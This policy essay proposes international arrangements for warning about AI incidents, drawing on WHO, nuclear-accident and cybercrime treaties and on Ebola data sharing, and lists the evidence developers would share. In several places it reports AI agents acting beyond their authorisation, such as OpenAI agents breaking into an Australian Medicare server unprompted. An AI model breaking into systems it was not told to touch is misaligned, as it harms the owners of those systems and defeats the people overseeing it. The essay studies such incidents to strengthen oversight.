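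Even a basic channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese electricity firm's network without being told to. Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could stop them from retaliating. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok (2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*) that named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures would help each side establish the other's intentions early. But the Chinese officials would have to believe the caller, which is easier if the two offices have already exchanged dozens of warnings about minor events. They would exchange few warnings through a channel reserved for national security events.

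Earlier direct lines have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. In both cases, the governments needed to talk because relations had broken down.

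The AI talks have survived some friction. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. The United States also tightened its limits on chip exports shortly before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This is mildly encouraging, although negotiating through a trade dispute is easier than answering the phone during a suspected attack.

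Who receives a warning also matters. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that in both the United States and China, the people who know most about testing advanced models often lack authority, while those with authority lack the expertise. In the United States, no single institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or for diplomacy on reducing AI risks. A warning from Beijing could reach a Treasury official who would then have to find someone able to understand it, much as OpenAI's email sat with a team in Canberra that took it for an ordinary vulnerability report.

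The channel also has no public role for companies. Unless American developers have to tell their own government about an incident, officials in Washington may have nothing to pass on. The channel leaves out every other country too, so Australia would not have learned of the Medicare breach through it. Singer (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the United States and China have to build the foundation for any global conversation, and he may be right about the politics.

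### What the UN and the AI institutes can do

The United Nations has the widest membership. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought together all 193 member states in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among specialists who had followed the event. Some saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape the rules for AI. Others found the debate abstract and doubted that it would produce results soon.

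The Dialogue can't run an emergency. It is a periodic meeting, so it has no duty officers to take a call and no power to question a developer. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members and a three-year term, may be a poor source of advice on whether an incident is an emergency. Its co-chairs declined to make any policy recommendations in its first report because they thought that would politicise its evidence, and advising on a declaration would be far more political.

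The Dialogue is better suited to preparing the rules. States could use it to agree on what an incident is, what a warning should contain and which countries may ask for help. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the policy institute Chatham House, consider consensus-driven forums too slow for an emergency but useful for developing common language beforehand. They also suggest that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. The office already exists and can do this within its mandate, without a new treaty.

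The national AI safety and security institutes have the technical knowledge that the UN lacks. These government bodies, in the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and elsewhere, test advanced models and already work together through an international network. Some also work directly with AI companies. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

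Their weakness is a lack of authority. The agreements are voluntary, and an institute that tests a developer's models usually can't order that developer to hand over its logs or switch a system off. Governments can also give the work to other agencies. Tanner and colleagues note that an American executive order of June 2026 put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of early access to advanced models and left the American institute's parent agency with a consultative role. The network was built for research, so it would need night staff, secure communications and legal permission to share a company's secrets before it could handle emergencies.

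### Two proposals for a response network

Wilkinson and colleagues want the institutes to host rapid-response teams of technical experts who would work across borders. The teams would diagnose the threat and help contain it, as WHO's teams do in outbreaks and computer incident response teams do after cyberattacks. Governments would give the institutes a formal role in crises and fund that role. The first teams would come from allied countries that already share intelligence, such as G7 or European Union members.

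Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes a similar network but includes China from the start. Its members would be bound to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crossed a border. Separate notification agreements between major economies would oblige each government to respond as far as its own laws allowed, and would set a minimum response that every signatory could manage. The article suggests that governments could put these agreements into effect within months.

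Including China would make the network much more useful, because Chinese developers make some of the world's most capable models, but it would also make members more cautious about what they shared. Engineers who might readily send a British colleague the details of an unpatched fault would hesitate to send them to a rival power, and Chinese engineers would have the same reservations about the United States. Chatham House's group of allies could start sooner and share more. The two designs could coexist if the wider network carried only short warnings, such as what had happened and what to switch off, while allies exchanged technical evidence among themselves.

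The Grok case supports only part of Just Security's proposal. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, and French authorities raided the offices of X in Paris. Regulators in the major jurisdictions all reacted within days, so they had enough information, but they lacked power over a company abroad. xAI blocked the images only in places where they were illegal. Faster data exchange would have changed little, whereas a duty on every government to respond might have closed some of the gaps. In the Medicare breach, by contrast, the Australian government had full power over its own server but hadn't heard about the intrusion.

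### Lessons from nuclear accidents and cybercrime

Governments have solved part of this problem for nuclear accidents. On 28 April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl, two days after the explosion and before the Soviet Union had told other countries. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect about a month after that. The United States, China and Russia belong to it.

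The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The responsible state must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, either directly or through the IAEA, the countries at risk. Each member names a contact point that others can reach at any hour, and the IAEA keeps the list. The notice covers the time, place and nature of the accident. As more information becomes available, the state adds the likely cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather, monitoring results and any measures to protect the public.

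A state is responsible for the activities of companies under its jurisdiction or control as well as its own. An AI treaty that copied this rule would require a developer's home government to warn the countries its systems might harm, which no current AI law does. The rule also allows for uncertainty, since it applies even when a release is only likely. But it requires notice "forthwith", which is vaguer than the 24 hours in the International Health Regulations (IHR), and a specific deadline would be better for an AI treaty.

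The duty doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may report voluntarily. When the convention was adopted, the five original nuclear powers said they would report those too. An AI treaty would probably need a similar exemption for military systems before the major powers would join. That would be a serious gap, though a voluntary clause would at least give governments a respectable way to report a military accident.

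The convention's other weakness is that nobody can force a state to admit to an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source and no country notified the others. The levels outside Russia were too low to endanger health, so the duty to notify may not have applied. Still, the system depends heavily on independent monitoring, which is harder for AI because an agent's actions don't leave physical traces that drift across borders.

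Cybercrime treaties provide a different model. Under the Budapest Convention of 2001, each member keeps a contact point available at all hours to help with investigations of computer crime. The contact point gives technical advice, finds suspects and collects evidence. It can arrange for a company to preserve data for at least 60 days while the foreign police prepare a formal request. The United Nations convention on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, provides for a similar network.

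Preserving evidence within hours would be valuable in an AI incident, because the developer may be the only one with the logs. But according to Just Security, the Budapest network serves only the convention's members and only for law enforcement. The convention's offences also require intent, so police could struggle to use the convention if an AI agent broke into a server that nobody had told it to attack. And the network's contact points mainly handle requests from investigators who already know about a crime. A network for AI would also have to carry unrequested warnings, as the nuclear convention does.

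### Comparing the hosts

Using an existing agency would save the years needed to build a new one. The IAEA and WHO already have duty officers, contact lists and experience dealing with frightened governments. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the financial authorities of major economies, extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. That would work well for a market crash, but poorly if the incident were a rogue coding agent. An agency tends to see the part of an incident within its own field, and few would know which questions to ask an AI developer.

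| Host | Speed | Technical knowledge | Legitimacy | Access to developers | In a political quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN body | Slow to set up | Little so far | Widest | Only through governments | Survives, but can lose members |
| Network of AI institutes | Potentially fast | Strongest | Limited to its members | Best, though voluntary | Allies would probably stay; China is the difficulty |
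| US–China channel | Potentially fastest | Depends on who answers | None for other countries | Depends on national law | Weak record |
| Existing agency | Fast within its field | Narrow | Good | Weak | Better than a new body |

These judgements are rough, since nobody has tested any of these hosts in an AI emergency, but they suggest that different bodies should receive warnings and make declarations. Warnings should go to the institutes, which are best able to understand them, with a common format and a desk staffed at all hours. Governments everywhere are meant to act on a declaration, so it should come from a body to which nearly all of them belong. A small unit inside an existing international agency could issue it, with technical advice from the institutes. The US–China channel would be a second route for the warnings that matter most to those two countries.

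Separating the two roles could leave the declaring body waiting for the institutes, as WHO's headquarters waited for reports from its regional office in 2014. To avoid this, the declaring body would need to receive every serious warning when the institutes do and have the right to question developers directly.

### One official or a committee

WHO's experience doesn't settle whether one official or a committee should declare an emergency. A director-general hesitated in 2014, and a committee hesitated over the Congolese epidemic of 2018–20. The quickest decision came in 2026, when Director-General Tedros declared an emergency before his committee had met, but a more timid director-general with the same power would have delayed.

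Suppose an official and a committee each miss 30% of real emergencies, and each wrongly want to declare an emergency in 10% of other cases. If both have to agree, they will miss 51% of real emergencies (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) and wrongly declare in 1% of other cases (0.1 × 0.1). If either can declare alone, they will miss only 9% of real emergencies (0.3 × 0.3) but wrongly declare in 19% of other cases (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). This assumes that their mistakes are independent. In practice both would be reading the same reports, so the difference between the two rules would be smaller.

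In a fast incident, missing an emergency does far more harm than a false alarm, so it is better to let either the official or the committee declare an emergency. A short expiry date would limit the damage from false alarms. For example, an official's declaration might lapse after 72 hours unless the committee confirmed it. The committee could also declare an emergency on its own if the official did nothing, which the IHR don't allow.

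Whoever decides will have to upset powerful people. WHO's member states elect the director-general, who can serve a second five-year term and so has a reason not to offend them. A single, longer term would remove that incentive. An AI committee would also have a conflict of interest, because many of the people who understand advanced models work for the developers or used to. The committee would need them as witnesses, but they shouldn't vote on incidents involving a company whose shares they own.

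### Goodwill and sanctions

WHO relies on the affected country to let in investigators and share its data. In AI incidents, the harm and the evidence are often in different countries. Australia had good reason to cooperate over the Medicare breach, but the logs were in the United States. An AI treaty should therefore let the country where the harm occurs request a declaration, and should not give the developer's home government the same opportunity to delay that the IHR give governments with an outbreak.

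The home government could still refuse to share evidence, and WHO's experience with such refusals is discouraging. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The IHR required a reply within 24 hours, but according to WHO's timeline, China replied on 3 January. China faced no penalty, because the regulations don't provide for any. Wilkinson and colleagues count WHO's lack of enforcement powers among the reasons for the disjointed response to COVID-19.

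Formal sanctions against a major power are unlikely to be any more realistic for AI. Instead, if a government or developer didn't answer within a day, the deciding body could have the right to assume for the time being that the worst plausible account was true and advise other countries accordingly. A developer that could disprove that account would then have a strong reason to do so quickly. The rule would sometimes be unfair to a company that was still searching its records, so a partial answer should be enough to suspend it.

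### If a leading AI country stays out

The United States has already shown that a leading country can refuse to be bound by international health rules. In July 2025 it rejected the 2024 amendments to the IHR, which its health secretary and secretary of state argued threatened American sovereignty. A country that rejects amendments normally remains bound by the older text, but since withdrawing from WHO the United States hasn't accepted the older text either. It hasn't abandoned multilateral talks on AI altogether, since it sent a White House adviser to speak at the Global Dialogue in July.

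The absence of the United States would matter more for AI than it does for Ebola. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Without the United States, a regime would have no home government to enforce its rules on most of the leading developers. China, meanwhile, is promoting the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement to establish it. If the two powers end up in separate organisations, a warning issued in one may not reach the members of the other.

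A regime can make it easier to take part without joining. Liechtenstein and the Holy See are parties to the IHR but not members of WHO, so a warning system doesn't have to require membership of a political organisation. An AI regime could accept a country's technical institute as a contact point even if its government refused to sign the treaty. It could also accept reports directly from developers, which might welcome reporting to one international address instead of 50 national ones.

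Members could also make incident reporting a condition of selling AI services in their markets, even if a developer's home government hasn't signed the agreement. Large markets such as the European Union can do this alone, and smaller countries could adopt the same condition together. The condition wouldn't bind a developer that sold nothing in those countries, and it might provoke trade retaliation from the developer's home government.

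The nuclear convention has a provision for this problem. A member that has no nuclear industry and borders a nuclear country that hasn't joined can ask the IAEA to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system. The equivalent for AI would be shared monitoring of public websites and government networks for signs of unauthorised agents. The outside researchers who traced OpenAI's agents in September 2026 were already doing some of this work.

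### Countries without AI developers

Most countries have no leading AI company, and many couldn't investigate a serious incident on their own. In more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The two aims overlap in an emergency, because a country needs to be able to examine a compromised server before it can tell others what happened to it.

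Wilkinson and colleagues propose regional crisis hubs with shared laboratories for examining AI systems, which would let several countries use experts none could afford alone. They also think "middle powers" such as Singapore, Switzerland and Qatar could provide neutral places to negotiate. A hub would help only if members had a right to its services, because a serious incident would hit many countries at once and the richest would otherwise be served first.

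Countries also need a say in the declaration. Under the IHR, at least one member of the Emergency Committee should be an expert nominated by the country where the event arises. An AI treaty could reserve a similar seat for an expert nominated by the harmed country, even if that country has no AI industry. It could also let a group of perhaps five small countries force the committee to meet within a day.

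A government may still be reluctant to use these rights. Tanner and colleagues describe countries that had joined an American technology partnership and wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. Such a government would hesitate to request an emergency declaration over an American product. It should be able to send its request confidentially through a regional hub, so that the developer's home government would learn that a country had been harmed but not, at first, which country had made the request.

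## What Ebola showed about sharing data and samples

A declaration can bring in people and money, but responders also need evidence, and whoever holds it may have reasons not to share it. During the West African epidemic, one research group put 99 Ebola genomes online as soon as it had them, while other laboratories left thousands of blood samples untouched in refrigerators. Some of them had much more to lose by sharing than others did.

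### Who held what

Four kinds of data mattered most, and each could change a different decision.

| Data | Main holders | Decisions it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Case lists: who fell ill, where, when and after contact with whom | Health ministries, treatment centres, field laboratories | Where to send staff, and whose contacts to trace |
| Genome sequences of the virus | A few research laboratories, mostly abroad | Whether to look for an animal source, and whether diagnostic tests still match the virus |
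| Blood samples | Field laboratories, later freezers in many countries | Which tests, drugs and vaccines developers could make and check |
| Trial results | Companies and research teams | Which treatments to keep using |

Responders needed case lists soonest, because they couldn't trace the contacts of patients they didn't know about. Modjarrad, Moorthy and colleagues (2016) write in *Developing Global Norms for Sharing Data and Results during Public Health Emergencies* that this data was released comparatively slowly early in the epidemic, and that the criteria for sharing it were unclear. Volunteers outside the official response copied figures from public reports into machine-readable files. According to Route Fifty's *Routine data sharing prepares for public health emergencies* (2016), 80% of the peer-reviewed modelling studies published during the outbreak used only open data. Even partial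 releases were evidently useful, though most modellers may have relied on open data because they couldn't get anything better.

### Ninety-nine genomes

A virus picks up small mutations as it spreads, so scientists can compare viral genomes from different patients to see which infections are closely related. An international group published the first three genomes from Guinea in April 2014. Two months later a team at the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, sequenced 99 more from patients at Kenema Government Hospital in Sierra Leone. Three members of the team recall in *Make outbreak research open access* (Yozwiak, Schaffner and Sabeti, 2015) that they immediately uploaded the data to GenBank, a free public database.

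The team published its own paper, *Genomic surveillance elucidates Ebola virus origin and transmission during the 2014 outbreak* (Gire, Goba and colleagues, 2014), on 28 August. The genomes came from 78 patients, more than 70% of those diagnosed in Sierra Leone from late May to mid-June. They showed that the virus had arrived from Guinea and was spreading from person to person, with no sign of new infections from animals. Responders could therefore concentrate on patients, contacts and burials. The genomes also differed from the viral sequences that five diagnostic tests detect, which gave laboratories a reason to check those tests.

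Drug and vaccine developers contacted the team, as did a leading evolutionary virologist, who helped work out when the strain had emerged. By October, outside researchers had published an analysis of the early spread, *Insights into the Early Epidemic Spread of Ebola in Sierra Leone*. Five co-authors of the team's own paper had caught Ebola and died before it was published.

Few other laboratories were as well placed to share as the Broad team. It had worked with colleagues in Kenema for a decade and had approval from Sierra Leone's health ministry and national ethics committee. It had also sequenced most of the country's known cases, so a rival would have struggled to overtake it.

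### Three months without new sequences

After the Kenema genomes were released, nobody made a new sequence public for three months, according to Yozwiak and colleagues. *Delays hinder Ebola genomics* (Vogel, 2014) reported on 7 November that the few groups with new data still hadn't released it, and that thousands of blood samples were sitting in refrigerators in Africa and Europe. By 3 October, countries had reported 7,492 cases, more than four times as many as when WHO declared the emergency. Scientists couldn't tell whether the virus was becoming more transmissible or changing in ways that would let it evade tests and vaccines.

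Some of the delay was hard to avoid. Vogel blames the all-consuming response to the epidemic, bureaucratic obstacles and chaotic record keeping. It was also often unclear whether data belonged to the local government or to the people who had collected it. Researchers had private reasons to wait as well. Some believed a journal would reject a paper if its main findings were already public, and some feared that others would analyse their data and publish first without crediting them. But a laboratory that hadn't sequenced its samples had no genomes to hold back, so these motives probably explain less of the gap than critics of hoarding assume.

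More genomes might not have changed much in September 2014, when the affected countries were short of beds and staff. They became more useful as cases grew rare. *Rapid outbreak sequencing of Ebola virus in Sierra Leone identifies transmission chains* (Arias, Watson and colleagues, 2016) describes how sequencing viruses inside the country linked apparently isolated cases to known chains of infection. Responders can use such links to see where they have missed someone. By June 2016, after the epidemic had ended, the open collection used in *Identifying spatio-temporal dynamics of Ebola in Sierra Leone using virus genomes* held 1,610 genomes, about one for every 18 reported cases.

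### Where the blood went

The dispute over blood samples lasted much longer. *Challenges to biobanking in LMICs during COVID-19* (Singh, Cadigan and Moodley, 2021) reports that more than 50,000 samples left West Africa for unidentified laboratories, mostly in rich countries, without state authorisation or proper consent from patients. WHO tried to inventory the samples after the epidemic, but some governments refused to cooperate. Scientists in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone couldn't get access to the samples for their own research. One argument for restricting access was that someone could use the virus as a weapon.

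The journalist Emmanuel Freudenthal investigated the exports for The Telegraph in February 2019, and African Arguments' *Insiders Insight* summarises his findings. The three governments had known little about the exports. When some of them wrote to the laboratories to assert ownership, some laboratories didn't respond. Many of the patients he interviewed would have agreed to the research if anyone had asked them.

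The best-documented collection is the one that Public Health England, the British government's health protection agency at the time, moved to the United Kingdom in 2015. It held about 9,955 samples left over from the agency's three laboratories in Sierra Leone, of which 1,108 had tested positive for Ebola, according to Hannigan, Whitworth and colleagues (2019), in *The Ministry of Health and Sanitation, Sierra Leone*. The Sierra Leonean government approved the transfer, although nobody had asked the patients for consent to research. Public Health England's *Secure specimen transfer from Ebola Biobank to the UK* (2019) also mentions an export permit from the country's pharmacy board. If the total of 50,000 includes these samples, the charge that all 50,000 left without state authorisation is too sweeping.

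The written terms are good for Sierra Leone. It still owns the samples, and its chief medical officer nominates three members of the group that decides who may use them. Researchers also need approval from the national ethics committee and must sign a contract that protects Sierra Leone's rights to any resulting inventions and requires the researchers to publish.

Access is harder in practice because only laboratories with the highest level of biological containment can receive untreated samples, although the British agency can inactivate the virus first. Applicants normally pay for preparation and delivery, but the group may waive the charge for researchers from poorer countries. A Sierra Leonean professor co-led one of the first four projects, and researchers at British institutions led the other three.

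Sierra Leone has since tightened its rules for clinical trials. *Regulating clinical trials in a resource-limited setting* explains that anyone sending trial samples abroad now needs an export permit, evidence of informed consent and a transfer agreement, and must report the results every year. A doctor treating a ward of dying patients in an outbreak may not be able to meet these conditions, though they are reasonable for a planned trial.

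### A drug from a free sequence

A virus's genetic sequence can be as useful to a drug company as the virus itself. In March 2014 a 28-year-old Guinean woman caught Ebola, and her blood sample went to European laboratories. The Bernhard Nocht Institute in Hamburg posted her virus's genome on GenBank. The American company Regeneron downloaded it, synthesised parts of the virus and used them to develop an antibody treatment. It filed a preliminary patent application for the treatment in January 2015.

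*Ebola: Company avoids benefit-sharing obligation by using sequences* (Hammond, 2019), a briefing for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that a laboratory that received a vial of the virus from Hamburg had to negotiate with Guinea before using it commercially, while anyone could download the sequence without conditions. By May 2019 the US government had paid Regeneron, the company that used the sequence, more than $190 million and had contracted to pay another $215.8 million. Hammond found no public sign of any agreement with Guinea.

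Regeneron did nothing illegal, according to Truthdig, because Guinea had no law requiring companies to share such benefits. The company produced a drug that people with Ebola needed, and open access probably helped it start quickly. But unconditional release, which had made the Kenema genomes so useful, left Guinea with nothing to bargain with. Researchers who wanted faster sharing and governments that wanted a fair return were asking for different rules.

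### What researchers and journals agreed

The first reforms mainly addressed researchers' worries. On 1 and 2 September 2015, WHO brought scientists, companies, funders, journal editors and officials from more than 20 countries to Geneva. The editors promised that early disclosure in an emergency would not count against a later paper. *Can Data Sharing Become the Path of Least Resistance? (2016)*, an editorial in PLOS Medicine, lists BMJ, the Nature journals, the New England Journal of Medicine and the PLOS journals among those present.

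Participants also agreed to make sharing the default, so that anyone withholding data would have to explain why. They wanted model contracts ready before the next outbreak, because negotiating the use of data had caused delays. For clinical trials, they thought the usual 12 months between the end of a study and the release of its results was far too long in an emergency. They asked researchers to commit to a deadline before each trial began, but didn't set a new limit themselves.

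On 10 February 2016, nine days after WHO declared an emergency over the Zika virus, more than 30 organisations made similar commitments in the *Statement on data sharing in public health emergencies*, issued by the British research charity Wellcome. Journals agreed to make their Zika papers free to read and to accept work already posted as a preprint, a draft put online before peer review. Funders agreed to require that researchers arrange to share interim and final data "as rapidly and widely as possible".

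The journals' promise was easy to keep and removed a specific fear. The funders' promise was vaguer, with no deadline or penalty. A year later, *Progress in promoting data sharing in public health emergencies* (Littler, Boon and colleagues, 2017), some of whose authors worked for Wellcome and WHO, acknowledged that there was no clear path to putting the commitments into practice. The obstacles it listed were unequal funding, unclear ownership, weak incentives and doubts about who would benefit from the research.

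Yozwiak and colleagues had suggested a more concrete deal, based on the Human Genome Project. In 1996 the project's main laboratories agreed to release long stretches of DNA sequence within 24 hours of assembling them, and in return they kept the right to publish first on their complete data. For outbreaks, Yozwiak and colleagues proposed that other scientists respect the publication plans of whoever released the data, perhaps for six months. Researchers would then be fairly sure of a reward for sharing early, but the deal wouldn't help a health ministry, which doesn't need a journal article and may be worried about paying for the vaccine.

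### The bargain in the Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 gave governments a much stronger reason to ask what they would get in return for sharing data and samples. South Africa took part in trials of AstraZeneca's vaccine and then paid twice as much per dose as European countries, as Singh and colleagues note. When WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, they left the rules for this exchange to an annex. The agreement can't open for signature until they finish the annex, an arrangement that *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls unusual.

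The annex would create a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. Countries would quickly share samples and sequences of viruses and other microbes that could cause a pandemic. In exchange, they would get a share of the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests, and perhaps technology and royalties. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic agreement on hold* (2026) reports that a bloc of about 100 low- and middle-income countries wants these benefits to be mandatory.

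Negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's members make decisions, gave them another year. *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes two detailed proposals that arrived in July.

The African governments want a "federated" system, in which samples and data stay under the control of the country or a regional centre. A user would register once, send an analysis to wherever the data was, and get back only the results. A manufacturer would accept the data holder's terms and sign a contract with WHO, promising to donate 10% of any product it developed and supply another 10% at cost.

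The European Union's "hybrid" system would let countries keep using several platforms for sequences, including existing databases. Physical samples would travel through a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates. Users' binding obligations would depend on the kind of user and on whether WHO had declared an emergency or a pandemic.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) points out that both proposals include binding contracts. The dispute is over who has to sign and when. Critics of the European plan say it would still let people obtain samples without benefit-sharing conditions, and sequences through databases that allow anonymous use. A company could then do what Regeneron did. Supporters reply that scientists already use many platforms and that a treaty should work with those platforms.

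Governments also disagree about which diseases the annex should cover, and the outcome could decide whether it would help with Ebola at all. The draft covers microbes that could cause a "pandemic emergency", and Ebola has so far caused only the lower level of international emergency. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, another Third World Network report, that some rich countries at the September talks wanted access to such microbes without promising products during a lower-level emergency. One delegate from a developing country said that without contracts and early benefits, developing countries would accept no duty to share.

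After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The aim is still to finish by May 2027.

### Speed against guarantees

There is decent evidence that bargaining during an outbreak slows the response. When MERS, a severe respiratory disease, appeared in Saudi Arabia in 2012, uncertainty about intellectual property led to disputes that delayed access to samples. In an epidemic growing as fast as West Africa's did in 2014, the number of cases could about double during a four-week contract dispute, before the makers of a diagnostic test started work.

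African negotiators answer that their system needn't be slow. They cite a European network for human genetic data, which they say can respond to queries across 22 countries in about 5 to 30 minutes. That would be quick enough for almost any purpose if users had already signed the contracts. But many countries would first have to build and staff their data centres. A system that returns only results also suits people who already know what to ask. The Broad team's release attracted experts whom nobody had thought to invite, and they could examine the genomes however they liked.

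The argument that countries will withhold samples without guarantees has a clear precedent in Indonesia, which in 2007 refused to give WHO samples of the H5N1 influenza virus unless it was sure of access to the resulting vaccines. It feared that companies would get the virus for free, patent a vaccine and sell it at a price Indonesians couldn't afford. *Equitable data sharing in epidemics and pandemics*, a literature review, quotes a finding from interviews that unless issues of equity are dealt with, "data will not be shared at all."

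That prediction is too strong, because scientists have shared sequences from the 2026 Ebola outbreak on various platforms even though the annex doesn't exist yet. Governments seem more likely to share late or incompletely than to refuse outright, and outsiders would find late or incomplete sharing harder to detect. Governments also lose some bargaining power once an infected traveller reaches another country, because laboratories there can sequence the virus. Pakistan's delegate had a reasonable reply to this in November: "Availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

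A government deciding whether to share will discount a promised benefit by the chance that it won't arrive. If officials think there is a one in five chance that 5 million promised doses will come in time, the promise is worth about 1 million doses to them. The harm from sharing may be more certain, especially if other countries respond with travel restrictions. Contracts that companies had already signed and couldn't easily escape would help more than more generous promises.

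Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group, proposes that a company's obligation to share benefits should not depend on where it got the data. Governments would require any company registering or selling a pandemic product to show a binding agreement with WHO on access to the product. Scientists could then publish sequences at once without giving up the source country's claim to benefits. This would have closed the gap that Regeneron used, if the rule had covered Ebola drugs.

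It seems the better design for sequences, but it depends on regulators in the largest markets, and the United States has left WHO. African governments would give up their leverage over data in return for other countries' promise to enforce the rule, so they have reason to want the rule in force before they do.

Blood samples need stricter control than data because each experiment uses some of them up and live virus is dangerous to handle. An ethics committee can reasonably take time over a long-term research project, but a laboratory checking whether a test works needs samples within days. The source country could approve that use in advance, with a standard contract and a short list of laboratories, and leave other research to the slower ethics review.

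## What AI developers and governments would have to share

Unlike blood samples, which run out, log files can be copied without limit. Every copy of evidence about AI is another chance for a trade secret, a private conversation or a method of attack to leak. A regime would therefore have to decide, for each kind of evidence, the minimum responders need to do their job.

### Six kinds of evidence

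| Evidence | Who holds it | What it could reveal | The least that would usually suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected systems and versions | The developer, and businesses that built products on the model | Which customers are exposed | Name, version and dates of use |
| Activity logs | The developer or operator; victims have their own server logs | Users' conversations, software design, gaps in security | The part covering the incident, with the rest preserved |
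| Signs of the same attack or fault | The developer, victims, security firms | What an attacker should change to avoid detection | Network addresses, account patterns, typical commands |
| Test results | The developer, sometimes an AI institute | Capabilities, and ways around safeguards | How often the fault recurred, in how many runs, under what conditions |
| Access to the model | The developer | Capabilities, some of which a rival could copy with enough queries | Supervised use on the developer's own computers |
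| Model weights | The developer, or anyone if the model is open | Everything needed to run the model indefinitely | Usually nothing beyond a digital fingerprint of the file |

After the Medicare breach, Services Australia needed the commands that OpenAI's agent had run on its server, with the times and network addresses, but not the rest of the agent's research on medical spending. Someone investigating why the agent broke in would need more, including its instructions and any reasoning it wrote down, so preserving the whole log is more urgent than sharing it.

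Signs of an attack stop being useful once the attackers learn that defenders have them. After the espionage campaign of 2025, other developers would have wanted to know which accounts and addresses the attackers had used, so that they could check their own customers. They would have needed that information early and in confidence.

A developer that reports it "could not reproduce" a fault would also have to share how many times it tried, because the result means little without that number. If a fault has probability p in each run, the chance of never seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n, or about 1% after 300 runs without the fault. At that rate, an agent that runs a million times a day would repeat the fault about 10,000 times daily.

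Investigators who test the model themselves need the version that caused the incident, with the same tools and safeguards. The public version of OpenAI's model would have been a poor guide to the Medicare agent's behavior, because the agent lacked the usual safeguards. Developers would have to keep a working copy of any model involved in a serious incident, even after retiring it.

Weights should almost never leave the developer. If thieves have copied them, the developer can share the file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, so that other companies can search for it. This finds only exact copies, because any change to the file changes the code. Investigators might need the weights if the developer had collapsed or was suspected of rigging its tests, but even then they could work inside the developer's data centre.

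### What existing rules ask for

Governments already have a common form to start from. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, published in February 2025, contains 29 criteria for describing an incident and leaves each country free to respond under its own laws. The OECD began with 88 candidates from sources including a public database of AI incidents and a product recall portal. Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory, including a description of the incident, so the form is short enough to use in an emergency, although it seems better suited to comparing incidents afterwards than to stopping one.

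*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports all draw on the same standard content. An official could then match a developer's report of the cause with a hospital's report of the harm.

The EU's Code of Practice asks for much more detail. A signatory's report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events and the model involved. It also covers what the company has done in response and what it recommends the authorities do. The report includes a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. The company updates the report at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and keeps its records for at least five years.

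California's SB 53 requires only four things in an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It would have helped if the Medicare email had included the last of these. The law keeps reports out of public records. It also directs officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to another part of government, but not the risk to people who never hear about the incident.

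For deciding who may see what, cybersecurity teams have a simple convention, the Traffic Light Protocol. The sender marks each message with a colour:

- **Red:** only the individuals who receive it may know.
- **Amber:** recipients may tell colleagues and clients who need to know. A stricter version excludes the clients.
- **Green:** recipients may share it within their professional community but not publicly.
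- **Clear:** anyone may see it.

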